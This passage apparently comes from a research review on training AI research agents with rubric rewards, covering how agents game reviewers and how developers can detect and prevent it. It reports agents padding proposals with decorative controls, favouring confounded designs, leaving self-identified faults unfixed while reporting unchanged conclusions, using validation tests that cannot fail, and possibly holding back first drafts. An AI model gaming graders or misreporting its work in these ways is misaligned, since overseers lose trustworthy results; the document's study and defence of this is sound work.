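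The team tried two versions. In one, the predictor's records stayed fixed. In the other, the team stopped three times to run the current proposals the predictor rated highest, then added the measured results to its records. For a longer comparison, they extended training and did this a fourth time.

With fixed records, the predictor initially picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of the longer run, this had fallen to 37%. Independent errors alone would only push accuracy towards 50%, so the predictor must have overrated the worse proposals by more than the real difference between them and the better ones. With updated records, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

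For example, the predictor predicted that one change to an optimiser would bring an improvement of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward's scale, but the real result was −1.46. With fixed records, the policy kept proposing the change, which rose from 30% to 79% of the training proposals for that type of model. With updated records, the first round of real experiments exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

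Training was still useful despite the predictor's errors. The table shows the average improvement in real experiments on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text). The last three rows all used 200 real experiments in total.

| Source of the proposals | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without past records | 6.5 |
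| Trained policy, 200 fixed records | 14.8 |
| Trained policy, records updated with random current proposals | 10.8 |
| Trained policy, records updated with the highest-rated current proposals | 17.1 |

Lin and colleagues think that running the highest-rated proposals works best because it corrects the mistakes that training is about to reinforce. Random checks can miss those mistakes, though they may still be useful as a deterrent. The gains are the strongest evidence so far that an agent can learn from predicted results to propose changes that work. Because the gains came from real experiments, persuasive writing can't have produced them, as it can a reviewer's high score.

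But the environment fixed the reference model, the training budget and the measure of success, so the policy only chose what to change and didn't have to design a test. Proposals didn't include a choice of controls, so the policy could not earn reward by adding one for show. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the same reward would teach an agent to design a sound comparison.

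### Why rewarding success isn't enough

A sound experiment can show that a method doesn't work. A reward for success counts that result as a failure, even if it settles an important question. Such a reward can also favour an unsound design over a sound one.

In the earlier example with 200 models per arm, suppose the new training method is equally likely to have an effect of 0.5 standard deviations or no effect. If both arms get the same data, the study has a 52% chance of a significant result. If the new method also gets the extra data, worth 0.3 standard deviations, the chance rises to 93%. An agent rewarded for positive results would therefore do better with the confounded design.

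Information theory offers a way to score the two designs by how much they would reveal. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. The information that a study is expected to provide is

I = H(chance of a positive result) − average H(chance of a positive result once the truth is known)

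The second term is the uncertainty that would remain in the result even for someone who already knew whether the method works.

| Study | Chance that the method works | Chance of a positive result | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound comparison, open question | 50% | 52% | 0.85 bits |
| Sound comparison, method almost certain to work | 95% | 95% | 0.25 bits |
| New method also gets more data | 50% | 93% | 0.08 bits |

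The study least likely to get a positive result provides the most information. The confounded study provides about a tenth as much, and only if the reader knows how much the extra data helps.

Better comparisons don't solve the problem in the second row, where an agent can raise its success rate by testing only methods that almost everyone expects to work. The experiments would be sound, but few of them would teach anyone much. Scientists face a similar incentive when journals prefer positive results, and Registered Reports help to reduce it.

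A developer could reward expected information instead, but would need a believable estimate of how likely the method was to work. If the agent supplied that estimate, it could raise its reward by claiming to be undecided about everything. The developer would also need to know how likely a positive result would be if the method had no effect, and a reviewer who misses a confound will misjudge that probability. None of these forecasting projects rewards expected information.

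Failed experiments were still useful to Lin and colleagues. The optimiser change that scored −1.46 would have received a strongly negative reward, but its result corrected the predictor and steered the policy away from a mistake it had been learning to repeat.

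## How can a reviewer-pleasing proposal be detected before the study is run?

A reviewer can test a single proposal to decide whether the study is worth running. A developer can also monitor an agent or a reviewer across many proposals to check whether the review scores are still reliable.

| Method | What it checks | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each named control | One proposal | No known trials |
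| Compare what rival explanations predict | One proposal | Agents choosing their own experiments, but not reviews of agents' proposals |
| Run the planned analysis on simulated data | One proposal | Social science, and a similar check in a project with agent-proposed experiments |
| Plant flaws and count how many get through | A review process | Proposals reconstructed from human papers |
| Compare safeguards named with flaws repaired | An agent | Related behaviour in complete research runs, but not in proposals |

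### Deleting each control

For each control in a proposal, the reviewer can cross out the sentence that names it and ask what the researchers would do differently. The control is decorative if they would still assign treatments the same way, take the same measurements, run the same analysis and reach the same decision from the same result.

In the worked example, deleting "controls for model size" changes nothing, because the plan already gives every model the same architecture. If the plan had a sentence giving both arms the same training data, deleting it would change which data each arm gets, and the extra data could again explain the result.

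A proposal that Ho and colleagues reconstructed from a conference submission contains both a sentence that affects what the study measures and one that doesn't. It describes a speech model that learns from audio and video but needs only one of them when used. The hypothesis is that this model will outperform one trained on audio alone and need less computing than one that uses both. The first experiment includes an audio-only baseline with the same number of parameters as the new model. Without that baseline, the study would lose a comparison, and a better score could simply come from a bigger model. The experiment also promises to compare efficiency, but all three of its metrics concern speech quality, so deleting the promise would not change the measurements. GPT-5.4 noticed that the efficiency metrics were missing but still judged the proposal sound.

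A control can also change the procedure without helping to answer the question. Suppose the agent adds a third arm that trains the old method on the smaller data set with different random seeds. Deleting this arm would change the experiment, but the arm doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. So the reviewer also has to ask which rival explanation the control rules out.

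The deletion test can't detect a control that the agent left out. A reviewer could cross out every decorative sentence in the confounded proposal without removing the confound.

### Comparing what rival explanations predict

A reviewer can find a missing control by listing the possible explanations for a positive result and writing down what each one predicts. If they all predict the same result, the study can't distinguish between them.

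| Explanation | Original design | Both methods get the larger data set | Original design plus a third arm: old method, larger data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new method helps | New method wins | New method wins | New method beats both old-method arms, which tie |
| Only the extra data helps | New method wins | Tie | The two arms with more data tie and beat the other |
| Both help | New method wins | New method wins | New method wins, and the old method does better with more data |

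The first design gives the same result in every row. The size of the difference wouldn't identify its cause, since a small gap could come from the extra data or from a method that works less well than the agent expected. A comparison with equal data would show whether the method helps, and the third arm would also show whether the extra data helps.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that for an experiment to be useful, researchers should state in advance which result would support one hypothesis and count against at least one rival. Agents often fail to do this. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of model and software each attempt 100 research tasks, then had another agent inspect the complete record of all 800 runs. In 52.5% of runs, the agent claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it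 didn't. In 44.6%, the agent set a condition for disproof that could not be met. The inspecting agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (κ = 0.75), so these figures are probably roughly right.

The problem seems to vary between models. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents had to work out the laws of invented physical worlds. Nine of 50 failed runs failed mainly because the agent measured only what its leading hypothesis predicted. Eight of those nine runs were by Claude Opus 4.7 and one was by GPT-5.5.

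In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested how well agents choose experiments that distinguish between known rival explanations. An agent had five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a chemical reaction. It chose the starting amounts of catalyst, raw material and product, and then learned how well each mechanism fitted the measurements. The most accurate method was a program that simulated all 20 mechanisms under each candidate experiment and chose the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less accurate than this program but better than two simpler methods that didn't simulate the mechanisms.

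Checking that a proposal lists rival explanations isn't enough, because the experiment it proposes may still not answer its question. In one case, two agents correctly narrowed a reaction down to the same few mechanisms. One proposed starving the reaction of raw material, which should slow or stall it under one mechanism but not under two others. The other wanted to find out whether the catalyst's activation was reversible, but proposed adding product, which doesn't directly test that.

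Requiring agents to write out predictions may not help either. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to do so, model judges gave all nine higher average scores for their predictions. But the models' accuracy at identifying the mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents could therefore fill in a table of predictions just to please the reviewer. It seems safer for the reviewer or a rival to write the predictions.

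*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses such rivals to generate experiments. Two agents each defend a theory and propose an experiment whose outcome their own theory predicts and the other doesn't. *EvoSCM* (2026) has a single agent look for the intervention on which the predictions of its competing hypotheses differ most. A reviewer could have one model argue that the new training method works and another argue that the extra data explains any improvement. If the extra-data explanation also predicts every positive result the study could produce, the design needs to change.

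### Running the analysis on simulated data

A simulation turns these predictions into numbers. Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, explain how researchers can do this before collecting any data. They write four parts of the study as computer code. For the worked example, these would be:

- **Model:** how the world might work. Each trained model's score is the sum of an effect of the method, an effect of the extra data and random variation with a standard deviation of 1.
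- **Inquiry:** what the researchers want to know, which is the effect of the method.
- **Data strategy:** how they get the data. They train 64 models with each method, and the new method gets the larger data set.
- **Answer strategy:** how they turn data into a conclusion. They compare the two average scores with a two-sided 5% test.

The program generates data using a true effect that the programmer chose, runs the planned analysis and compares the estimate with that effect. The average error over thousands of repetitions is the bias. The share of significant results is the power when the true effect is nonzero, and the false-alarm rate when it is zero.

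By the normal approximation, simulations of the confounded comparison would give roughly these results:

| Simulated world | Average estimate | Bias | Significant results | Significant results if both arms get the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the method nor the extra data has an effect | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| The method adds 0.5, the data nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 81% | 81% |
| The method adds nothing, the data 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% | 5% |
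| The method adds 0.5, the data 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Over 99% | 81% |

In the first two worlds the design looks excellent, with no bias, the right false-alarm rate and adequate power. Its fault shows up in the third world. Noticing it wouldn't take many repetitions, since with 1,000 runs the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is only 0.7 percentage points. To a reviewer who looks only at power, the design looks best in the last row.

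Blair and colleagues point out that researchers must state the inquiry to calculate bias, but not to calculate power. A proposal can therefore include a complete power analysis without making clear what effect the study is supposed to measure. In 2017 the team surveyed 30 tools for planning studies, most of them power calculators. Twenty-eight could calculate power for a simple comparison of averages, but none could calculate bias.

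A simulation can also reveal faults that are hard to see in a list of controls. Blair and colleagues reconstructed a randomised study of community health monitoring in Uganda that had found fewer child deaths and higher weights among surviving infants. In their simulation, the programme saves some frail infants. These infants weigh little, so comparing survivors understates the programme's effect on weight, even with random assignment.

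Simulation can also test whether the analysis code works. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a study of research methods for information systems, the planned analysis found an effect in 4.7% of 1,000 simulated data sets that had none, close to the intended 5%, and reached 94% power when there was an effect. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, where agents had helped to design the experiments, the team similarly ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls with known answers before using it on the results. These checks can catch a broken script, but they can't detect a confounded comparison.

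### Who writes the simulated world?

An agent that writes its own simulation can leave out the confounder. If its code has no term for the effect of extra data, the simulation can produce only the first two rows of the table, and the confounded design passes. This can happen without dishonesty, since an agent that overlooked the confounder in the proposal will probably overlook it in the simulation too. Blair and colleagues warn that researchers can choose assumptions that let a design pass any such test. Fei and colleagues found a related problem, with agents in 69% of their runs relying on shortcuts such as a validation test that couldn't fail.

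Someone other than the agent should therefore supply the rival worlds. A reviewer could list everything that differs between the arms, then, for each difference except the method, simulate a world in which that difference affects the outcome and the method does nothing. In the example, these differences would include the extra data and perhaps longer training, which often goes with it. This takes little imagination, but the proposal must describe both arms in enough detail. Ding and colleagues report that few research agents include checks for faults such as changing the method, data set and settings all at once.

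The agent may object that the reviewer's world is unrealistic. Blair and colleagues suggest that a critic of a data analysis has a good case if the alternative does as well as the original under the researcher's assumptions and better under the critic's. The same test applies to the choice of data. In the table, equal data does as well as the original design in the two worlds without a data effect, and removes the bias in the other two. The agent therefore has no statistical reason to refuse equal data and would have to argue that it costs too much.

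Language models could suggest some of the rival worlds. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends using language models as a first pass to estimate plausible effects and to generate data that break a plan's assumptions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated survey respondents to look for flaws in a study before real people take part. But a model from the same family as the agent may overlook the same confounder the agent did, so a model from another family or a person would be a better choice.

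### Planting flaws in the review queue

These tests take too long to apply to every proposal when a developer trains an agent on thousands of them. A faster alternative is to measure how often the reviewer misses flaws that the developer already knows about, such as those in the pairs that Ebadian and colleagues built.

Suppose a developer takes 40 proposals that experts consider sound, plants one serious flaw in each and mixes them with ordinary proposals. The reviewer approves 12 of the 40, so the estimated miss rate is 30%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases:

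[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer misses 12 of 40 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate (p = 0.3, n = 40, z = 1.96) runs from about 18% to 45%. With 400 planted flaws and the same observed miss rate, the interval would narrow to 26–35%. Even if the reviewer caught all 40 flaws in the smaller set, its true miss rate could be as high as 9%.

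Small samples are particularly poor at detecting change. If the true miss rate rose from 30% to 50% during training, two separate samples of 40 flaws would show a significant increase a little less than half the time. An overall rate can also hide a specific weakness. If five of the 40 flaws are confounded comparisons and the reviewer misses all five, the total number of misses could still be 12, but an agent in training would have found a dependable way to get a flawed design past the reviewer.

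The developer should plant the flaws in proposals the agent has written recently. A frozen grader will give much the same answers to the same 40 proposals throughout training, even if the agent's writing changes. Planting similar flaws in newer proposals would show whether the agent's current style makes those flaws harder to catch. But the newer proposals may already contain other faults, so the reviewer should get credit only for naming the planted one. Someone also has to check beforehand that the proposal didn't already have that flaw.

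This still measures only the flaws that the developer thought to plant. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalisation gap could supplement the planted flaws, but both depend on the rubric and miss whatever it omits.

### Counting safeguards and repairs

A developer can also test the agent by asking it to revise drafts with planted flaws, without telling it what the flaws are. The developer then counts how many revisions name a safeguard against that kind of flaw and how many actually remove the flaw. The figures below are invented.

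| Stage of training | Revisions that name a relevant safeguard | Revisions that repair the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% |
| Step 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Step 200 | 95% | 48% |

In the first 100 steps, the agent gets better at both mentioning safeguards and repairing flaws. After that, it mentions safeguards more often without making more repairs, as one would expect if it were learning to please the reviewer. Repairs must be counted by a grader that knows what the planted flaw was, because one that gives credit for mentioning a safeguard would count many of the remaining flaws as fixed.

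Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for proposals, but in complete research projects agents often identify a fault without fixing it. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent, tasked with forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems, diagnosed its own baseline as broken. It could have fixed the baseline with one line of code, but it left the baseline unchanged and opened the abstract with the wrong claim. Fei and colleagues are less confident in this type of label than in others, because it requires more judgement about what the agent should have done.

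Other studies describe similar behaviour. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open scientific problems, agents recognised that they hadn't met a requirement and documented the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent trying to identify a molecule noticed that its answer predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, but it kept the answer. In a case study in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agent's final self-review warned against reading too much into a null result from six hand-designed statistics. The human expert's main criticism was also that the work generalised too far from limited experiments.

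Reviewer-pleasing probably doesn't explain most cases in which an agent names a fault without fixing it. In 800 runs, Fei and colleagues found only one borderline case of an agent gaming its review score. Agents evidently leave named faults unfixed even when they aren't trying to impress a reviewer, so the gap between faults named and faults fixed has to be compared with the same agent's gap before training. If the gap widens as the review score rises, the reward is a plausible cause. An agent trained in the same way on a different reward would be an even better comparison.

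### False alarms

A complete, conventional proposal may also be sound. Controls and power analyses became standard because they often help, so an agent that has learned to design better experiments should also mention them more often. A control included for show isn't a fault in itself. A plan with equal data in both arms would still answer the research question if the agent also drew attention to a control for model size.

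Surface features carry some information, at least in human proposals. Ho and colleagues found that a simple length cut-off would reject 59% of unsound proposals, but also 37% of sound ones. This 22-point gap is slightly larger than the 18-point gap the average language model achieved with the ordinary prompt.

Rejections by suspicious reviewers also do little to identify flawed proposals. With Ho and colleagues' strict prompt, models rejected an average of 61% of the sound proposals whose papers the conference had chosen for oral or spotlight presentation, so doubts about which proposals were really sound don't explain the harshness. In a batch of 100 proposals, 20 of them flawed, a reviewer with the average rejection rates under that prompt would reject 16 of the flawed proposals and 51 of the 80 sound ones. Only 24% of the rejected proposals would be flawed, compared with 20% of the whole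 batch.

Monitoring should include unaltered sound proposals as well as proposals with planted flaws. A reviewer that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, and only its rejection of the sound proposals would show that it is useless.

A plan can also leave out something the agent would do anyway. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated versions of real laboratories, compared the decisions in each agent's written plan with its decisions during the experiments. Decisions stated in full in the plan earned 87% of the available score, but decisions missing from the plan still earned 62%. Eleven decisions lost their score despite being stated in full. In nine of these, the agent carried out the decision as planned but then made a mistake in interpreting or reporting the results, which no review of the plan could have caught.

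Before rejecting a plan over a missing detail, a reviewer can ask the agent what it intends to do. If the reviewer suspects a confound, they can name the rival explanation and show that it predicts the same result as the agent's hypothesis. The agent or another reviewer can then check that objection, which they couldn't do with a complaint that the proposal looks too polished.

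## What makes such proposals harder to produce?

Developers can change what the grader rewards, how it combines its marks, what feedback the agent sees, or what happens after a proposal passes. Several papers from 2026 report gains from changing the rubric reward, but they trained models on medical questions, science questions and general chat. None tested whether its remedy leads to fewer confounded comparisons in research proposals. For each remedy, we therefore ask what would happen to the confounded study from the earlier example, in which the new training method also gets more data.

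### Hiding part of the rubric

In rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, the reward ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step:

reward = Σ (m × w × s) / Σ (m × w)

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. The same criteria apply to all answers to the same question, so the comparison between them stays fair. A stock paragraph that satisfies one generic criterion gets no reward when that criterion doesn't count, which should make it a less reliable source of reward.

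The team trained models with and without dropout and had a stronger judge score the models' answers to separate questions. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
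| About half the criteria hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the fall in scores after the peak but did much less to raise the peak. In science, the best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout. A developer with a good held-out grader would therefore gain more from stopping early, as Goel and colleagues did, than from dropout alone.

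Most of these results come from single runs, and one repetition did not reproduce the gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, the ordinary run averaged 23.2% late in training. With half the criteria hidden, one run averaged 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing because it is larger than this difference between runs. The repetition also weakens the case for block dropout, a variant that hides near-duplicate criteria together. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but these left out an earlier pair of runs for the 4-billion-parameter model, in which block dropout scored lower (25.1% against 26.2%).

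Dropout also doesn't correct a rubric with the wrong priorities. In the earlier ten-criterion example, the flawed plan failed only the criterion on isolating the cause, while the sound plan omitted three minor items. If five of the ten criteria count at each step, the sound plan scores higher in only 6% of cases, the two tie in 26%, and the flawed plan scores higher in 68%. Yang and colleagues suggest never hiding the most important criteria, though they haven't tested this. Always counting the criterion on isolating the cause, along with four of the other nine, helps, but the sound plan still scores higher in only 12% of cases and lower in 40%.

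### Making padding costly

An ordinary rubric reward measures how much of the required content an answer includes, and the answer loses nothing for whatever else it contains. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a second measure, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. They call the combined reward FORK and calculate it in four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
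2. For each rubric item, a grader marks the sentences that help to meet it. Each item has one point to share among them, so three sentences about the same power analysis get a third of a point each.
3. The grader sets a threshold, and sentences with enough points count as necessary. It separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
4. Precision (P) is the share of sentences that pass both tests. Recall (R) is the ordinary rubric score.

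The reward is

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β above 1 gives more weight to recall. With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.

Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this reward and several alternatives. GPT-5.4 then compared the answers with those of the untrained model, without using the rubric.

| Reward | Rubric score | Necessary and correct sentences | Preferred to the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
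|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Overall preference, without a rubric score | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

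Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics give too little weight to absence-based criteria. The third row shows that raising those weights barely changed the length or precision of the answers, and the preference rate on HealthBench fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%. A language model chose the new weights, so larger increases might have worked better, but the result is evidence against a simple imbalance in weights being the main cause.

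FORK's advantage over the overall-preference reward is small on this measure. With a different judging prompt, the two were almost equal on HealthBench (88.6% and 89.4%). FORK's main benefit is better coverage of the rubric. Necessity is also still hard to judge. The training grader's decisions had a correlation of 0.70 with those of three frontier models for factual correctness, but only 0.53 for necessity.

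Suppose a research plan meets nine of ten rubric items and 12 of its 15 sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.9 and its reward is 0.85. If the agent adds ten sentences to meet the last item and only one is necessary and correct, precision drops to 0.52 and the reward falls to 0.68. If the agent instead meets the item with one sentence, the reward rises to 0.90. FORK would therefore push an agent towards short plans in which every sentence is necessary and correct.

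The decorative control is such a sentence. "Controls for model size" is true, and if the rubric asks for a control, the grader will probably count it as necessary. FORK could even discourage agents from admitting that the extra data might explain the result, because that admission would count as unnecessary unless a rubric item asked for limitations.

### Checking that the required content is there

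Graders also give credit for content that an answer lacks. To measure how often, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training, had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the relevant criterion, and had the graders mark the shortened answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Deleting only generic sentences left 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit in place, respectively, so the graders did respond to the missing content, but far too weakly.

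The same test would work for graders of research proposals. A developer could take a sound plan, delete the sentence that gives both arms the same training data, and see whether the grader still gives credit for a fair comparison. If it usually does, training against that grader can't teach an agent to include the sentence.

MetaRubric's remedy is to replace the single mark for each criterion with three, and to count only the lowest:

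criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required information or action appears, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. If a plan includes a promise to compare the methods "fairly" but never mentions data, a grader applying this rule should give it a low coverage score, which a high satisfaction score can't offset.

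The method also adapts the rubric between stages of training. It raises the weight of criteria groups that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor items from outweighing essential ones. A model uses the policy's answers to rewrite ambiguous criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a rewrite only if it improves agreement with a panel of models on separate answers and passes a further check that the meaning is unchanged.

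On PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical abstracts, models trained this way were 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than models trained with plain GRPO. But some newer variants of GRPO did nearly as well without any of these changes. MetaRubric beat the best variant for each model by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

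Adapting the rubric seems to have mattered more than the evidence checks. For a 4-billion-parameter model on the hard part of HealthBench, freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score of 13.0 by 3.2 points, while removing the checks lowered it by 1.2. But a model trained from the start on the final rubric scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for one trained with plain GRPO and a fixed rubric. Developers therefore probably couldn't adapt a rubric to one agent and then reuse it to train another.

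MetaRubric keeps the original requirements by design, so it can make a vague requirement for a fair comparison more precise but can't add one that was missing. It also depends on a grader to judge coverage and support. An agent could write in one paragraph that both arms use the same data and describe different data sets in another, and the grader would have to notice the contradiction.

### Attacking the rubric before training

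A developer can look for requirements missing from a rubric by trying to write a bad answer that gets full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect, and names the defect. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is present and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds before training begins.

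For the training-method study, the attacker might write the confounded proposal. A new criterion could then require either that both arms use the same data or that a third arm separate the two effects. Ordinary generated rubrics may well lack a criterion this specific. Adding criteria in this way seems the most promising change to the rubric itself for addressing inferential weaknesses.

It also makes the quality judge's job easier than ordinary review, because the attacker states the defect and the judge only has to confirm it. In tests by Ebadian and colleagues, such hints helped both models and people. But the attacker has to find the confound first, and it may miss the same confounds as the agent in training.

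The published tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, safety and chat. A grader using the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects (71.7%) or wrote answers without deliberately making them bad (72.8%).

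Models trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Training on these rubrics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on one chat benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right, because you can't tell from a better final score what the models exploited during training.

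A repair only has to lower the bad answer's score to be accepted. In one of the tests, the rubrics had between four and five equally weighted criteria on average. A plan that failed only the new criterion could therefore still score almost 0.8, while a sound plan with two minor omissions would score about 0.6. Finding the missing requirement helps less than it should if the grader averages it with the other criteria.

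### Letting a fatal flaw sink the score

A different way of combining marks would stop polish from making up for invalidity:

reward = V × S

S is the ordinary rubric score, and V is 0 if the grader finds a fatal flaw and 1 if it doesn't. In the earlier group of four plans, the flawed plan that named everything scored 0.9 and the sound plan scored 0.7. With this rule and a perfect grader, the three flawed plans score 0 and the sound plan still scores 0.7. The sound plan's advantage rises from zero to +1.73, and the flawed plans can't raise their scores by covering more checklist items.

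*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version in a benchmark of 300 design tasks from machine-learning papers. GPT-5.2 compares each plan with the published design and gives up to five points for each of six parts: the main experiments, ablations, further analyses, data sets, baselines and metrics. A part scores zero if the grader finds an invented source, a metric that doesn't fit the task or a violation of a stated constraint.

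The rule affects only the part with the flaw. A plan that relies on a data set that doesn't exist can still earn 25 of the 30 points if everything else is perfect. The list of fatal flaws doesn't include confounding. The rule applied to between 0.7% and 14% of plans, depending on the model and whether it could search the web. Liu and colleagues use the scores to compare models and don't train on them, so nobody knows how an agent would adapt to the rule.

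The stricter version, which gives the whole plan a zero, works only as well as the grader can spot the flaw. Ho and colleagues' approval rates show what could happen. If both plans in the table passed, the polished but flawed one would earn 0.9 and the sound one 0.7.

| Reviewer deciding whether a plan has a fatal flaw | Passes flawed plans | Passes sound plans | Average reward, flawed | Average reward, sound |
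|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 20% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 74% | 92% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With the average model and the ordinary prompt, the flawed plan still scores slightly higher than the sound one. The strict prompt puts the sound plan ahead but gives a zero to nearly two thirds of sound plans. GPT-5.4 does much better than the average model with either prompt, though training would favour whichever flawed plans it passes.

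A zero also carries little information. If the policy writes a sound plan 5% of the time, a group of 16 plans contains no sound plan in 44% of cases. Even a perfect grader would give every plan in such a group a zero, and the policy would learn nothing from it. A single exploit could then come to dominate the policy's plans, as one did in *Debate as Reward*. It might be safer to cap a flawed plan's score at 0.3 instead of setting it to zero. Flawed plans would still score below most sound ones, and those under 0.3 on the rubric would keep their relative ranking.

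### Feedback that is harder to please

*DeepInnovator* uses one model to comment on an agent's ideas and another to score them. It rewards improvement between drafts instead of the quality of the final draft. At each revision, the scorer receives the old draft, the new draft and the idea from the real paper, and scores both drafts. The reward is the difference between the two scores.

These differences add up over the revisions. If the scorer is consistent, everything in the middle cancels:

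total reward = score of the last draft − score of the first draft

If an agent is rewarded for how much its score improves between drafts, going from 4 to 7 earns more than going from 6 to 7. Training could therefore teach it to hold back in the first draft, for example by leaving out a control that it can add later. *DeepInnovator* reports that later drafts increasingly beat the first one before levelling off, but this would also happen if first drafts got worse. Scoring the final draft as well, or starting every agent from the same draft, would remove the incentive.

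A panel of five model judges preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's on novelty for 81% of topics and on detail for 94%. The gains were smaller, between 1 and 8 percentage points, on six of the general guidelines that Goel and colleagues had used. The trained model won at most 23% of feasibility comparisons against leading models. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much separating comments from scores contributed. The separation evidently didn't remove every way to raise scores without improving the idea, because the team had also noticed that length influenced the scorer and penalised ideas outside a range of 3,000 to 5,000 characters.

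Another option is to replace some of the grader's opinions with criteria that a program can check. The agent could submit a table listing the training data, model size, tuning runs and training time for each arm. A program would flag every difference between the arms other than the method. In the worked example, it would flag the training data, and the agent would have to equalise the data or add an arm. The program could also recalculate the power analysis and run the planned analysis on simulated data.

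An agent could still get past such a check by leaving out a row, or by entering equal values while describing something else in the text. But if the software that runs the experiment reads its settings from the same table, the experiment will use whatever the agent entered, so an agent that writes "same data" just to please the checker will get a study that uses the same data. This works best for computational research. A table can't ensure that a laboratory treats two groups of mice alike, and no program can decide whether a metric fits a loosely worded claim.

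Fan and Yoon tried a partial substitute for programs. In addition to scoring the answer with a rubric, they have a small model read it and take a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. They discard questions the model can answer without reading the answer. For a research plan, one question might be which data the old method trains on. Vague assurances of fairness wouldn't help the model answer it. The test can show that the plan states the relevant facts, but someone still has to judge whether those facts make a sound design.

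### Random checks and penalties

A developer who can't afford a careful review of every proposal can review a random sample of those that pass and penalise any serious flaws. Suppose that polishing a flawed plan raises its reward by g, the developer checks a share q of approved plans, and each check finds the flaw with probability d. Polishing stops paying on average if the penalty exceeds

g / (q × d)

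If the gain is 0.2 and a proposal has a 10% chance of being checked, and a check has a 70% chance of finding the flaw, the penalty must exceed 0.2 / 0.07, or about 2.9. That is nearly three times the highest possible rubric score. If checks find only 35% of flaws, the required penalty doubles to about 5.7. The lower rate is plausible, since people often overlooked the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues planted.

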